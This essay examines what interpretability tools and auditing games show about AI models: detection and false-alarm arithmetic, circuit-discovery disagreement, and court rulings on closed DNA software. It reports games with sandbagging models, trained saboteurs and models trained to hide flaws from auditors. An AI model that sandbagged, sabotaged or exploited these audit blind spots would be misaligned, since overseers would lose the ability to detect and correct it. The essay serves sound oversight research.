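gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's answer, given everything the auditor already has, including the model's own explanation. It measures how much the tool adds to what she could already work out about the answer. If the tool only repeats the model's explanation, *I* is zero and so is the gain.

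A supplier could therefore truthfully report that auditors using its tool found a flaw in a model, even if they would have found it just as easily by asking the model. A fair test needs a second group of auditors who have the same model and amount of time but not the tool. An outsider should ask for both groups' scores.

### False alarms

Every target in these games contained something to find, so the success rates can't show how often a tool would flag a benign model. Two other games included benign models, and their results were very different.

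In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a UK AI Security Institute game in which investigators tried to detect sandbagging, which means hiding abilities during a test. The investigators were given five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were benign, but the opposing team had given them odd habits to cause confusion. In the first phase, the investigators could question the models and probe their activations. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones, so they were right about one model in five. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also produced false alarms. In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they were right about two in five.

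An Anthropic game based on behavioural testing went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor reviewed the results of automated tests and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries missed the incriminating transcripts among thousands of others. This game was easier, though, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur referred to its "actual hidden goal" in its written reasoning.

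Investigators flagged all three benign models in the first phase of the sandbagging game and neither of the two in the sabotage game. Three out of three is compatible with any true false-alarm rate above about 29%, and none out of two with any rate below about 84%. Taylor and colleagues say their game is too small to give detection rates. The closest figure to a false-alarm rate for an NLA is the 4% of ordinary coding sessions that it marked as test-aware, but that rate is per transcript rather than per model, and it concerns test awareness rather than sandbagging or sabotage.

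### What a clean result is worth

For a tool with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the likelihood ratio is *d*/*f* for an alarm and (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) for a clean result.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tool's detection rate is 15%, the top of the range for NLAs without training data, and its assumed false-alarm rate is 3%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.97, or about 0.88, which lowers the odds to 0.097 and the probability only slightly, to about 8.9%. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.03, or 5, which raises the probability to about 36%.

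The 3% is an assumption. It has nothing to do with the "less than 3%" from the NLA game, which is how often agents without an NLA solved a model that really was flawed. Other assumptions give other results:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 8.9% | 36% |
| 15% | 0% | 8.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 3% | 1.1% | 77% |
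| 90% | 50% | 2.2% | 17% |

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends mostly on the tool's detection rate. Even if a tool with 15% detection never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability of a problem only from 10% to 8.6%. The strength of an alarm depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which researchers have measured least.

The 15% figure may understate how well the tools would do in a real audit. It is the rate at which one run finds the root cause, but a real audit would involve many runs and might raise an alarm over the chocolate alone. If ten runs succeeded or failed independently, at least one would catch the flaw about 80% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm would also rise, to 26%, but if all ten runs found nothing, the probability of a flaw would fall to about 2.9%.

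However, the runs probably aren't independent. If an NLA reads a layer where the flaw doesn't show up, running it ten times won't help much. In the earlier game with automated agents, a single agent won 13% of the time. At that rate, four independent agents would have about a 43% chance of at least one win, but pooling many agents raised the win rate only to 42%. Either the agents tended to miss for the same reasons or the pooling step discarded some right answers.

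### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

A detection rate from an auditing game applies to a released model only if the model's real flaws are about as easy to find as the planted ones. There is a fairly strong case that planted flaws are easier to find. Researchers usually plant them through brief, narrow training on a finished model, which seems to leave conspicuous traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can often recover the word by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation.

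Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. A more realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training, often made it harder to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The best results also generally required comparison with a copy of the model without the quirk, which an auditor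 of a real model will often not have. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting flaws, and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They then asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated the link between the two only 0.6% of the time.

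Three of the four researchers on this study had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The team also reexamined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the one about answers in Russian. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA's suggestions were still correct, but the investigators might have reached them without reading any activations.

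Planted flaws may also be harder to find than real ones. In AuditBench and the sandbagging game, people trained the models to avoid discovery, whereas a flaw that arises by accident may come with no such training. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so there was no plan for investigators to read. A model that worked out its own strategy might reveal it in writing, but it might also adapt to whatever the investigators tried, which the planted sandbaggers could not do.

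The negative result on natural behaviours is also limited evidence about hidden goals. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours whose causes anyone can test by editing the prompt, without an internal tool, and they accept that the tools are most valuable where no such check exists. The causes were also in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looked out of place. A hidden goal that persisted across conversations might look out of place, much as the secret word did. If so, auditing games may be a reasonable guide to claims in system cards that a model has no hidden goal, and the prompt-editing experiments may be a better guide to the claims they contain about why a model did a particular thing.

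Poor results in these games seem more informative than good ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work in a real audit. Good results are harder to generalize to real audits, because they may depend on traces that only narrow training leaves. If a supplier reports 90% detection on planted flaws, a cautious reader would use a lower number in the calculation, but she does not yet have a good way to know how much lower.

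## Would a second analyst reach the same result?

Before an interpretability tool gives a result, an analyst has to choose the prompts, the thresholds and the measure of success. A second analyst might reasonably choose differently and reach a different conclusion about the same model. A reader who has only the first analyst's report can't tell whether this would happen.

Published studies have reached different conclusions even in a very simple setting. Two teams studied small networks that learn to combine permutations, for example to find the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and in effect multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks rely on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of related permutations. Lan, Oozeer and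 colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that both papers had passed peer review and looked credible.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked and took a step towards combining the two accounts. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Their explanation gave such a proof three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five items. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee on their own. The third team could make this comparison because anyone can train the same networks. If the dispute had been about a closed tool's analysis of a closed model, it would probably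 still be unresolved.

### One model, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often analysts would disagree if they had the same model, task and software. The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

The method was circuit discovery. The software treats the model as 32,491 connections between components. It estimates how much the model's answer would change if the signal on each connection were replaced, then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects. An analyst has to make seven choices: how to rank the connections, what to replace the signals with, how to alter the prompts that supply the replacements, how to score the finished circuit, where to set the threshold for accepting it, how to word the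 prompts, and which random seed to use when sampling them. Mahale took every option for each choice from published code.

The original plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, or specifications. One of the ranking options crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a short statement of whether the behaviour sat mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. A provider might file this kind of statement under the EU AI Act's documentation rules.

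Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of specifications that gave a particular statement, *N* is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts study one model, and five reach one conclusion, three reach another and two reach a third. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 90, so *F* = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69, which means that two of these analysts picked at random would disagree about 69% of the time.

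Mahale also proposes a rule for when a provider may file such a statement as evidence. The share of specifications that produce the most common statement must be at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. For the ten analysts, that share is 0.5. If α = 0.2, the rule requires 0.8, so the provider could not file the statement.

GPT-2 small did a little worse than this invented example. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common statement, with a share of only 41.1%, placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers. These two statements would give a regulator quite different pictures of the model.

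### How much disagreement do the controls remove?

An obvious remedy is to make everyone use the same settings. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if a regulator standardised one choice and left the others to the analyst.

| What analysts hold fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Replacement for the signals | 70.1% |
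| Measure used to score the circuit | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

Circuit size, which results from the seven choices, makes the biggest difference. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, so some of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing a handful of connections near the output with a large part of the network.

The 27.1% also averages very different cases. Mahale's figures for each size count the size label as part of the statement, which barely changes the average. At 5,000 connections and above, every circuit produced the same statement, perhaps only because a circuit that large includes nearly every component. At sizes from 10 to 2,000, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining flips come from circuits of ten connections. The smallest circuits got only about half the answers right, roughly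 what guessing between the two names would achieve, so a competent analyst would probably not file one. But even with both extremes left out, two circuits of the same size, anywhere from 20 to 2,000 connections, produced different statements about 46% of the time.

Circuit discovery does pick up something about the model. The circuits disagreed 27.5% of the time, while random sets of connections of the same size disagreed 42.3% of the time. But random sets of 1,000 connections or more always produced the same statement, so they would have passed the filing rule with a top share of 100%. One weakness of the rule is that it tests whether analysts agree, so a statement vague enough to fit almost any circuit will pass easily.

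Mahale's 73% figure comes from one small, old model on one task, so it should not be read as the error rate of interpretability in general. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the work on a second model but had not yet run it. More than half of the specifications produced no statement, and just over half of those that did used the same scoring measure, out of four. Most readings that developers now report in system cards come from other kinds of tools. The study is better evidence that a respectable method can give contradictory answers than of how often today's tools do so.

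### Different circuits, same mechanism?

A defender of circuit discovery could reply that two circuits may look different and still describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give good evidence that this can happen in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, varying only how common the words were. In this task, a model that has read "A B C D" and later reads "A B C" must answer D. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but the connections found for one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

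Mahale answers that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable. They tended to be right on different examples, and they agreed almost exactly as often as their individual accuracies would predict. This answer seems weaker than Mahale suggests, because two circuits that are close to guessing will agree only by chance, whatever the model is doing. The largest circuits agreed on 92% of examples and also produced the same statement.

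Still, the objection is little help to someone who has to rely on a filed statement. If analysts can place the same mechanism in either "early layers" or "late layers", depending on their settings, nobody should treat the location given in the statement as a fact about the model.

### Noise, and explanations that fit equally well

Some of the disagreement is sampling noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the whole search each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap averages more than 80%, and disclosing when a result appears only under particular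 settings.

Better methods can reduce the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a way of scoring connections that gave circuits as stable as the leading method's, or more stable, when they resampled the prompts. But they also found differences that better scoring would not remove. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, its circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the groups barely overlapped. Two analysts who used different templates could therefore both be right about their own prompts. If they kept those prompts secret, readers would not know which behaviour each had explained.

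A deeper problem, which more data would not solve, is that an explanation can be non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations satisfy the same criteria equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combining the answers.

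In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the team found 85 different circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Selecting the simplest explanation didn't narrow the results to one.

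These are toy networks, and a large language model might be less ambiguous. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But larger networks had more explanations, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

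The same difficulty may affect natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate each explanation by random sampling, so even one analyst can get different texts by running the tool twice on the same activation. Reading many explanations for common themes deals with that fairly well. Two NLAs that score equally well but produce different explanations are a harder problem. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way, starting from Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking, and another from guesses that they had asked Claude to make false. The two reconstructed activations almost equally well, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance, but an AI judge rated 7.6% of the usual NLA's claims about the text as true, against 0.7% for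 the other.

So the reconstruction score did not distinguish an unreliable tool from a much less reliable one. Training did quickly remove an irrelevant enthusiasm for ancient Carthage that the researchers had planted in Claude's guesses. Anthropic's own NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better than either of these tools, with 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. But its reconstruction score was lower than theirs, at 61%. An outsider who received only the reconstruction scores would have ranked the three tools in the wrong order.

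Whether this matters depends on what the supplier claims. Any explanation that works may be good enough for an engineer who wants to predict or change a behaviour. But suppose the supplier claims that some component plays no part in a decision. If one perfect circuit leaves that component out and another includes it, whether the analysis supports the claim depends on which circuit the analyst happened to find.

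### Evidence from the wrong case

Two analysts may reach the same result even if the tool's output had little influence on either of them. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using audit reports written by an AI. A small language model had to report what each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies required, and cite evidence for its findings. Yoo gave it ten versions of the evidence for each passage, which produced 600 reports. One version included readings from inside another small model as it processed the passage, such as sparse autoencoder labels and logit lens outputs. In a control version, Yoo replaced these readings with ones from a different passage without telling the auditing model.

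The auditor cited the wrong readings almost as often as the right ones, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. Human reviewers gave 39 of the 60 control reports at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, although all of these reports badly misused the evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could still get the law roughly right because it could read the passage. A reader who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing wrong and might have taken the citations as further support.

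The right readings weren't much help either. Reports that used them scored 4.60 for correctness, compared with 4.68 for reports that used ordinary notes on the text, and tied their claims to the passage less well. Combining the notes with the readings made the reports slightly more useful, but the combined material was also much larger.

Yoo used a single small AI auditor and did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake. The task also favoured relying on the text, because a small model's activations add little to a law that the auditor can read. An auditor searching for hidden goals has no such text to rely on, so evidence from the wrong case might do more damage. The control of swapping in readings from another model would be worth copying there. If the auditor still reaches the same conclusion after the swap, the original readings weren't supporting it.

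### Settings that outsiders never see

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots appeared, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this story because probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers run the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison, and that they report every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

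A reader can correct for multiple tests only if she knows how many were run. In Mahale's results, about 44% of the specifications that produced a statement placed the behaviour in the late layers and about 48% in the early layers. If an analyst who wants the answer to be "late" tries three of these specifications at random, the chance that at least one gives that answer is 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%. For an analyst who wants "early", the chance is about 86%. Either could then submit a single result and defend every setting by citing published code.

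By the same arithmetic, a clean result is weaker evidence if the analyst picked it from several settings. With 90% detection and 3% false alarms, a clean result lowers a 10% chance of a flaw to about 1.1% if she fixed the settings in advance. If she instead tries ten settings and reports whichever one comes out clean, and their misses are independent, at least one will miss a real flaw 65% of the time, and the reader's estimate should fall only to about 6.7%. Settings of the same tool probably tend to miss the same flaws, so the true figure would lie between 1.1% and 6.7%.

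None of this requires dishonesty. An analyst may adjust a threshold because the first output looks like noise, and stop when the output makes sense. If she expects the model to be safe, a result that shows no problem will make sense to her sooner than one that does.

Psychologists faced a similar problem when many of their published findings failed to replicate, and one response was to register analyses before seeing the data. Mahale also published the plan before the main run, and logged every departure from it. Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to report cases where a method fails, and propose a public platform where others can add failed replications to published papers.

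If the tool and the model are both open, a sceptical reader can run the other settings herself, but with a closed tool she sees only the setting the supplier kept. The supplier could publish its flip rate and a list of everything it tried without releasing any code, but she would have to trust that the list was complete.

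## How have courts treated secret DNA software?

Criminal courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. A prosecutor offers a DNA comparison that a private company made with its own software. The company treats the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a trade secret, and the defendant objects that he can't challenge a calculation he isn't allowed to inspect. American judges have usually admitted the evidence, though often after the company had disclosed a good deal of other information about the software. In the best-known ruling for the defence, the court ordered access to the code but did not find the software unreliable.

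### What the software calculates

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at around twenty fixed places, called loci, where the number of times a short sequence repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele, and a person normally has two at each locus, one from each parent. If a sample comes from a single person, an analyst can often compare it with a suspect's profile by hand. Samples from guns are harder to interpret because several people may have touched the gun. Three alleles at one locus could come from two people or from three. When there is very little DNA, some alleles go undetected and stray ones appear, and the laboratory may be unable to draw any conclusion about the suspect.

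Probabilistic genotyping software can often still give an answer, which is why crime labs use it. The program tries many combinations of profiles that might have produced the mixture and works out how well each one explains the measurements. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(mixture, if the suspect contributed) / P(mixture, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

The program calculates both probabilities from its own model of how DNA mixtures behave, not from a count of hits and false alarms. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent point out in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (2022) that developers build contestable assumptions into such models and that analysts add more when they choose the settings.

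### From Frye to Rule 702

American courts use two main tests to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The older one comes from Frye v. United States, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1923. Under Frye, a judge admits evidence from a scientific method if specialists in the field generally accept the method.

In 1993 the Supreme Court held in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced Frye in federal courts. Rule 702 covers expert testimony. The expert must be qualified, the method reliable and the evidence relevant, and the side offering the evidence has to show that all this is more likely than not. To decide whether a method is reliable, judges usually consider five factors:

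- whether anyone can test the method and potentially show that it is wrong
- how often it makes errors
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether other scientists have reviewed it before publication
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it, which was the whole of the Frye test

Judges can consider other factors, and they don't add the factors up into a score. A method reliable enough to admit can still give the wrong answer in a particular case, and the other side can argue to the jury that it did.

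States choose their own test. New York still uses Frye, and New Jersey used it in criminal cases until 2023. Under either test, the ruling can depend on which field the judge considers relevant. Forensic geneticists might accept a DNA program that software engineers would want to examine first.

### United States v. Anderson

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. The state crime laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun and couldn't determine whether Anderson's was among it. Investigators sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of Anderson having contributed. Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude this result. After hearing from Mark Perlin, who invented TrueAllele and founded Cybergenetics, and from two defence experts, the judge refused. Anderson then pleaded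 guilty while keeping the right to appeal, so no jury weighed the DNA evidence.

In March 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling. Judge Bove's opinion in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) goes through the five factors. The court reviewed whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, a standard that leaves trial judges a lot of room. But Bove also wrote more broadly that TrueAllele's method has adequate scientific foundations for use in federal trials.

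The government showed fairly easily that TrueAllele can be tested. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether TrueAllele includes those who contributed and excludes those who didn't. Anderson's lawyers could have run such tests themselves, because the government had offered them a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and about 27,000 other profiles from a university research laboratory.

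Cybergenetics had also run five other companies' or researchers' programs on the same data. Bove wrote that each gave a likelihood ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Perlin's own article about the case, Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, gives the figures:

| Program | Likelihood ratio for Anderson |
|---|---|
| likeLTD, version 5.5 | 1.71 thousand |
| Lab Retriever | 2.30 thousand |
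| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD, version 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

All six programs support the conclusion that Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but only two of the other five came close to TrueAllele's number. The highest ratio is about ten billion times the lowest. This spread doesn't prove that TrueAllele was wrong, because a program that makes less use of the measurements should give a smaller ratio, and Perlin describes the two programs that gave trillions as the most powerful. Still, a juror would probably react very differently to "two thousand" and "11.5 trillion". All six programs also used the same laboratory data, so their agreement wouldn't have revealed a contaminated sample.

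For error rates, the government relied partly on a 2014 study that Perlin carried out with Virginia's forensic science department. TrueAllele's false-positive rate in the study was 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Perlin estimated that human analysts make errors in 2% to 6% of comparisons. False positives in the study also became rarer as the likelihood ratio rose. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, Perlin estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion.

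Nobody could have measured that last figure directly. Even if the defence had made 27,000 independent comparisons with people who hadn't contributed, and found no false match, the true rate of false matches could still have been as high as one in 9,000, at 95% confidence. An estimate of one in 146 trillion must therefore come largely from calculation, and it holds only if the program and the laboratory both worked properly. If a mistake such as a swapped sample or a bug gives one innocent person in 100,000 an enormous reported likelihood ratio, then the real likelihood ratio of such a match can't be more than about 100,000, whatever figure the program reports. A ratio of 100,000 would still be strong evidence against a man whose ID was in the bag.

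Anderson argued that the published error rates left out mistakes by analysts. Analysts tell the program how many people they think contributed to the mixture, set parameters for damaged DNA, and decide how many times to run it. Bove answered that the Third Circuit had already accepted fingerprint identification, which involves more human judgement, and that testing would expose mistakes that changed the result. According to Perlin, Cybergenetics ran TrueAllele on the gun data five times with consistent results. This is useful, but a second analyst might have chosen different settings, as researchers do when they search for circuits in a language model.

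The government had little trouble satisfying the standards factor. An FBI-linked working group had published guidelines for validating these programs in 2015, and two standards bodies had published a joint standard in 2020. Cybergenetics supplied a written summary of how it thought TrueAllele complied. The defence disagreed with parts of the summary and wanted general software engineering standards to apply as well. Bove thought the disagreement over the summary was a matter for cross-examination, and held that the dispute over software engineering standards was no legal ground for excluding the evidence.

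The government also produced 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. Bove thought Perlin's authorship mattered little because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. That seems to give it too little weight. Reviewers can find faults in a study's design and reasoning, but they normally accept the reported data and don't usually rerun the software. A study by people with nothing to gain from the result would have been better evidence.

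In a New Jersey case about STRmix, a rival program, the Monmouth County Prosecutor (2025) gave a practical reply to this complaint, asking who else would do such studies if the developers didn't. One defence expert had estimated that he would need another six to eight months to evaluate the data from a single laboratory's validation.

To show general acceptance, Perlin testified that around 400 organisations had used TrueAllele over more than 25 years and that courts had admitted its results in 37 cases. More than 250 criminal defence teams had also used it, which makes it harder to dismiss as just a prosecutor's tool.

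### Why the defence didn't get the source code

Anderson's experts said software averages six errors per thousand lines of code. Perlin had said in an earlier case that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, so at that rate it would contain about 1,000 errors. Most might be harmless, but the defence argued that it needed the source code to find out.

Bove refused, mainly because the legal question was whether the defence could test the method, and it could do that without the code. The defence already had the algorithm (the mathematical procedure the code carries out) and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. It could also have compared these with the code of the other programs, which was readily available. Bove also wrote that the Daubert test is not a way for defendants to obtain documents, and that prosecutors have separate duties to hand over evidence that helps the defence.

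The running copy and the profiles were much more useful than the change log or the other program's code, because a serious bug might produce a wrong answer on a mixture with known contributors. A change log lists only the bugs that the company has already found, and another program's code can't reveal a mistake in TrueAllele's. The defence also had trouble pointing to a specific error. One of its experts had already seen TrueAllele's code in another case, United States v. Ellis, but identified no particular error from it at Anderson's hearing.

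The defence experts also testified that computer scientists and software engineers don't generally accept TrueAllele. Bove held that this was the wrong community to ask. Earlier Third Circuit cases had defined the relevant community narrowly, as the forensic identification community for fingerprints and forensic geneticists for an older DNA method. He also saw no clear limit to Anderson's argument, since scientists in almost every field use software.

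The worry about where to stop is reasonable, because courts would have to exclude a great deal of sound evidence if every laboratory instrument needed software engineers' approval. But a court could limit the requirement to programs whose main calculation no analyst could do by hand. Geneticists are the right people to judge whether TrueAllele's statistical model is sensible, but whether its 170,000 lines of code carry out that model correctly is at least partly a question for software engineers.

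Other appeals courts have mostly ruled the same way. In United States v. Gissantaner (2021), the Sixth Circuit held that STRmix was reliable enough to admit. In People v. Wakefield (2022), New York's highest court found that TrueAllele was generally accepted and upheld the refusal to disclose its source code.

The Ninth Circuit was more doubtful in United States v. Russell (2024), a ruling that doesn't bind later courts. It held that the trial judge had erred by admitting STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing, and that the error might have mattered. It relied heavily on a draft report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bove noted that the final report dropped the draft's concern about a lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures. The final report kept the complaint that too little data was public for an independent assessment, but Bove replied that courts had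 never treated extra outside review as decisive.

### State v. Pickett

Five years earlier, state judges had ruled the opposite way on a request for the same code. In 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a shooting that killed one person. The laboratory couldn't use traditional methods on some of the DNA samples, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask but didn't link his co-defendant to any of the samples.

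Perlin testified for two days under the Frye test, which New Jersey still used, and the defence then asked for the source code before cross-examining him. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect the code on a computer the company provided, under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. The expert would be automatically liable for $1,000,000 for any breach. The company later softened some of these terms but kept the financial liability and the handwritten notes. Perlin estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He meant this as a reason the defence didn't need the code, but the appeal judges thought it showed that the company's offer was inadequate.

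In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division gave the defence access to the DNA software's code and development records under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. A defendant must first show a "particularized need" for access. The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

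The judges were unimpressed by the studies and rulings in TrueAllele's favour. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin wrote six of those and gave professional guidance on the seventh. Eighteen courts had refused to let defendants have the code examined independently, but the judges traced much of the reasoning to a single Pennsylvania ruling from 2012, Commonwealth v. Foley. That ruling had relied on two studies that Perlin co-wrote, and later courts had cited it with little further examination. The judges called the result a "house of cards", and they were right not to treat the eighteen rulings as separate assessments.

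They also argue that a likelihood ratio has no true value to test it against, because it expresses uncertainty under a particular model. An engineer can check a breathalyser, by contrast, by comparing its reading with the alcohol in a blood sample. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that the closest substitute for such a comparison was to examine whether the code carries out the method as described.

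This is partly right, because nobody can look up whether Anderson's ratio should have been 11.5 trillion or 11.5 billion. But testers can check a large set of ratios together. If the model is correct and the program implements it properly, the likelihood ratio averages 1 across samples in which an unrelated person contributed instead of the suspect. A ratio of *x* or more should therefore come up in at most one such case in *x*. If one unrelated person in 100 got a ratio above 1,000, the program would be overstating its evidence. This test works well for ratios in the thousands, but nobody can run enough samples to check ratios in the trillions.

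Unlike Bove, the New Jersey judges treated computer science as one of the relevant fields. They also noted that reviewers had found errors in rival programs' code, though they didn't suggest that TrueAllele must contain similar errors.

The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Bove decided whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury, while the New Jersey judges decided what the defence could see before a judge ruled on its reliability. A court could order disclosure and then admit the evidence. But the judges disagreed about whether it is enough for outsiders to run a program when they can't read its code.

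### What followed

Prosecutors quickly asked the New Jersey judges to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), they argued that the decision relied on incorrect information. *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings on access to its code, shows that the trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021 and that a motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later.

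The list also shows that few courts elsewhere followed. A Georgia trial court refused access to the code as recently as February 2026. One exception is a Virginia trial court, which had ordered disclosure in 2019 and issued a protective order the next year. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times and that appellate courts have upheld it in all nine appeals over its reliability. The New Jersey decision isn't among those nine because it concerned access to the code.

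New Jersey replaced Frye with a test much like Daubert in 2023. Two years later, in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a trial judge, Lemieux (2025), admitted STRmix results in a case involving four murders after twelve days of testimony and argument. This time defence experts had examined the source code under a protective order, and the defence conceded that it had found no bugs in the versions used. Disclosure did not ruin the prosecution's case, though the two sides still disputed how thorough the review had been.

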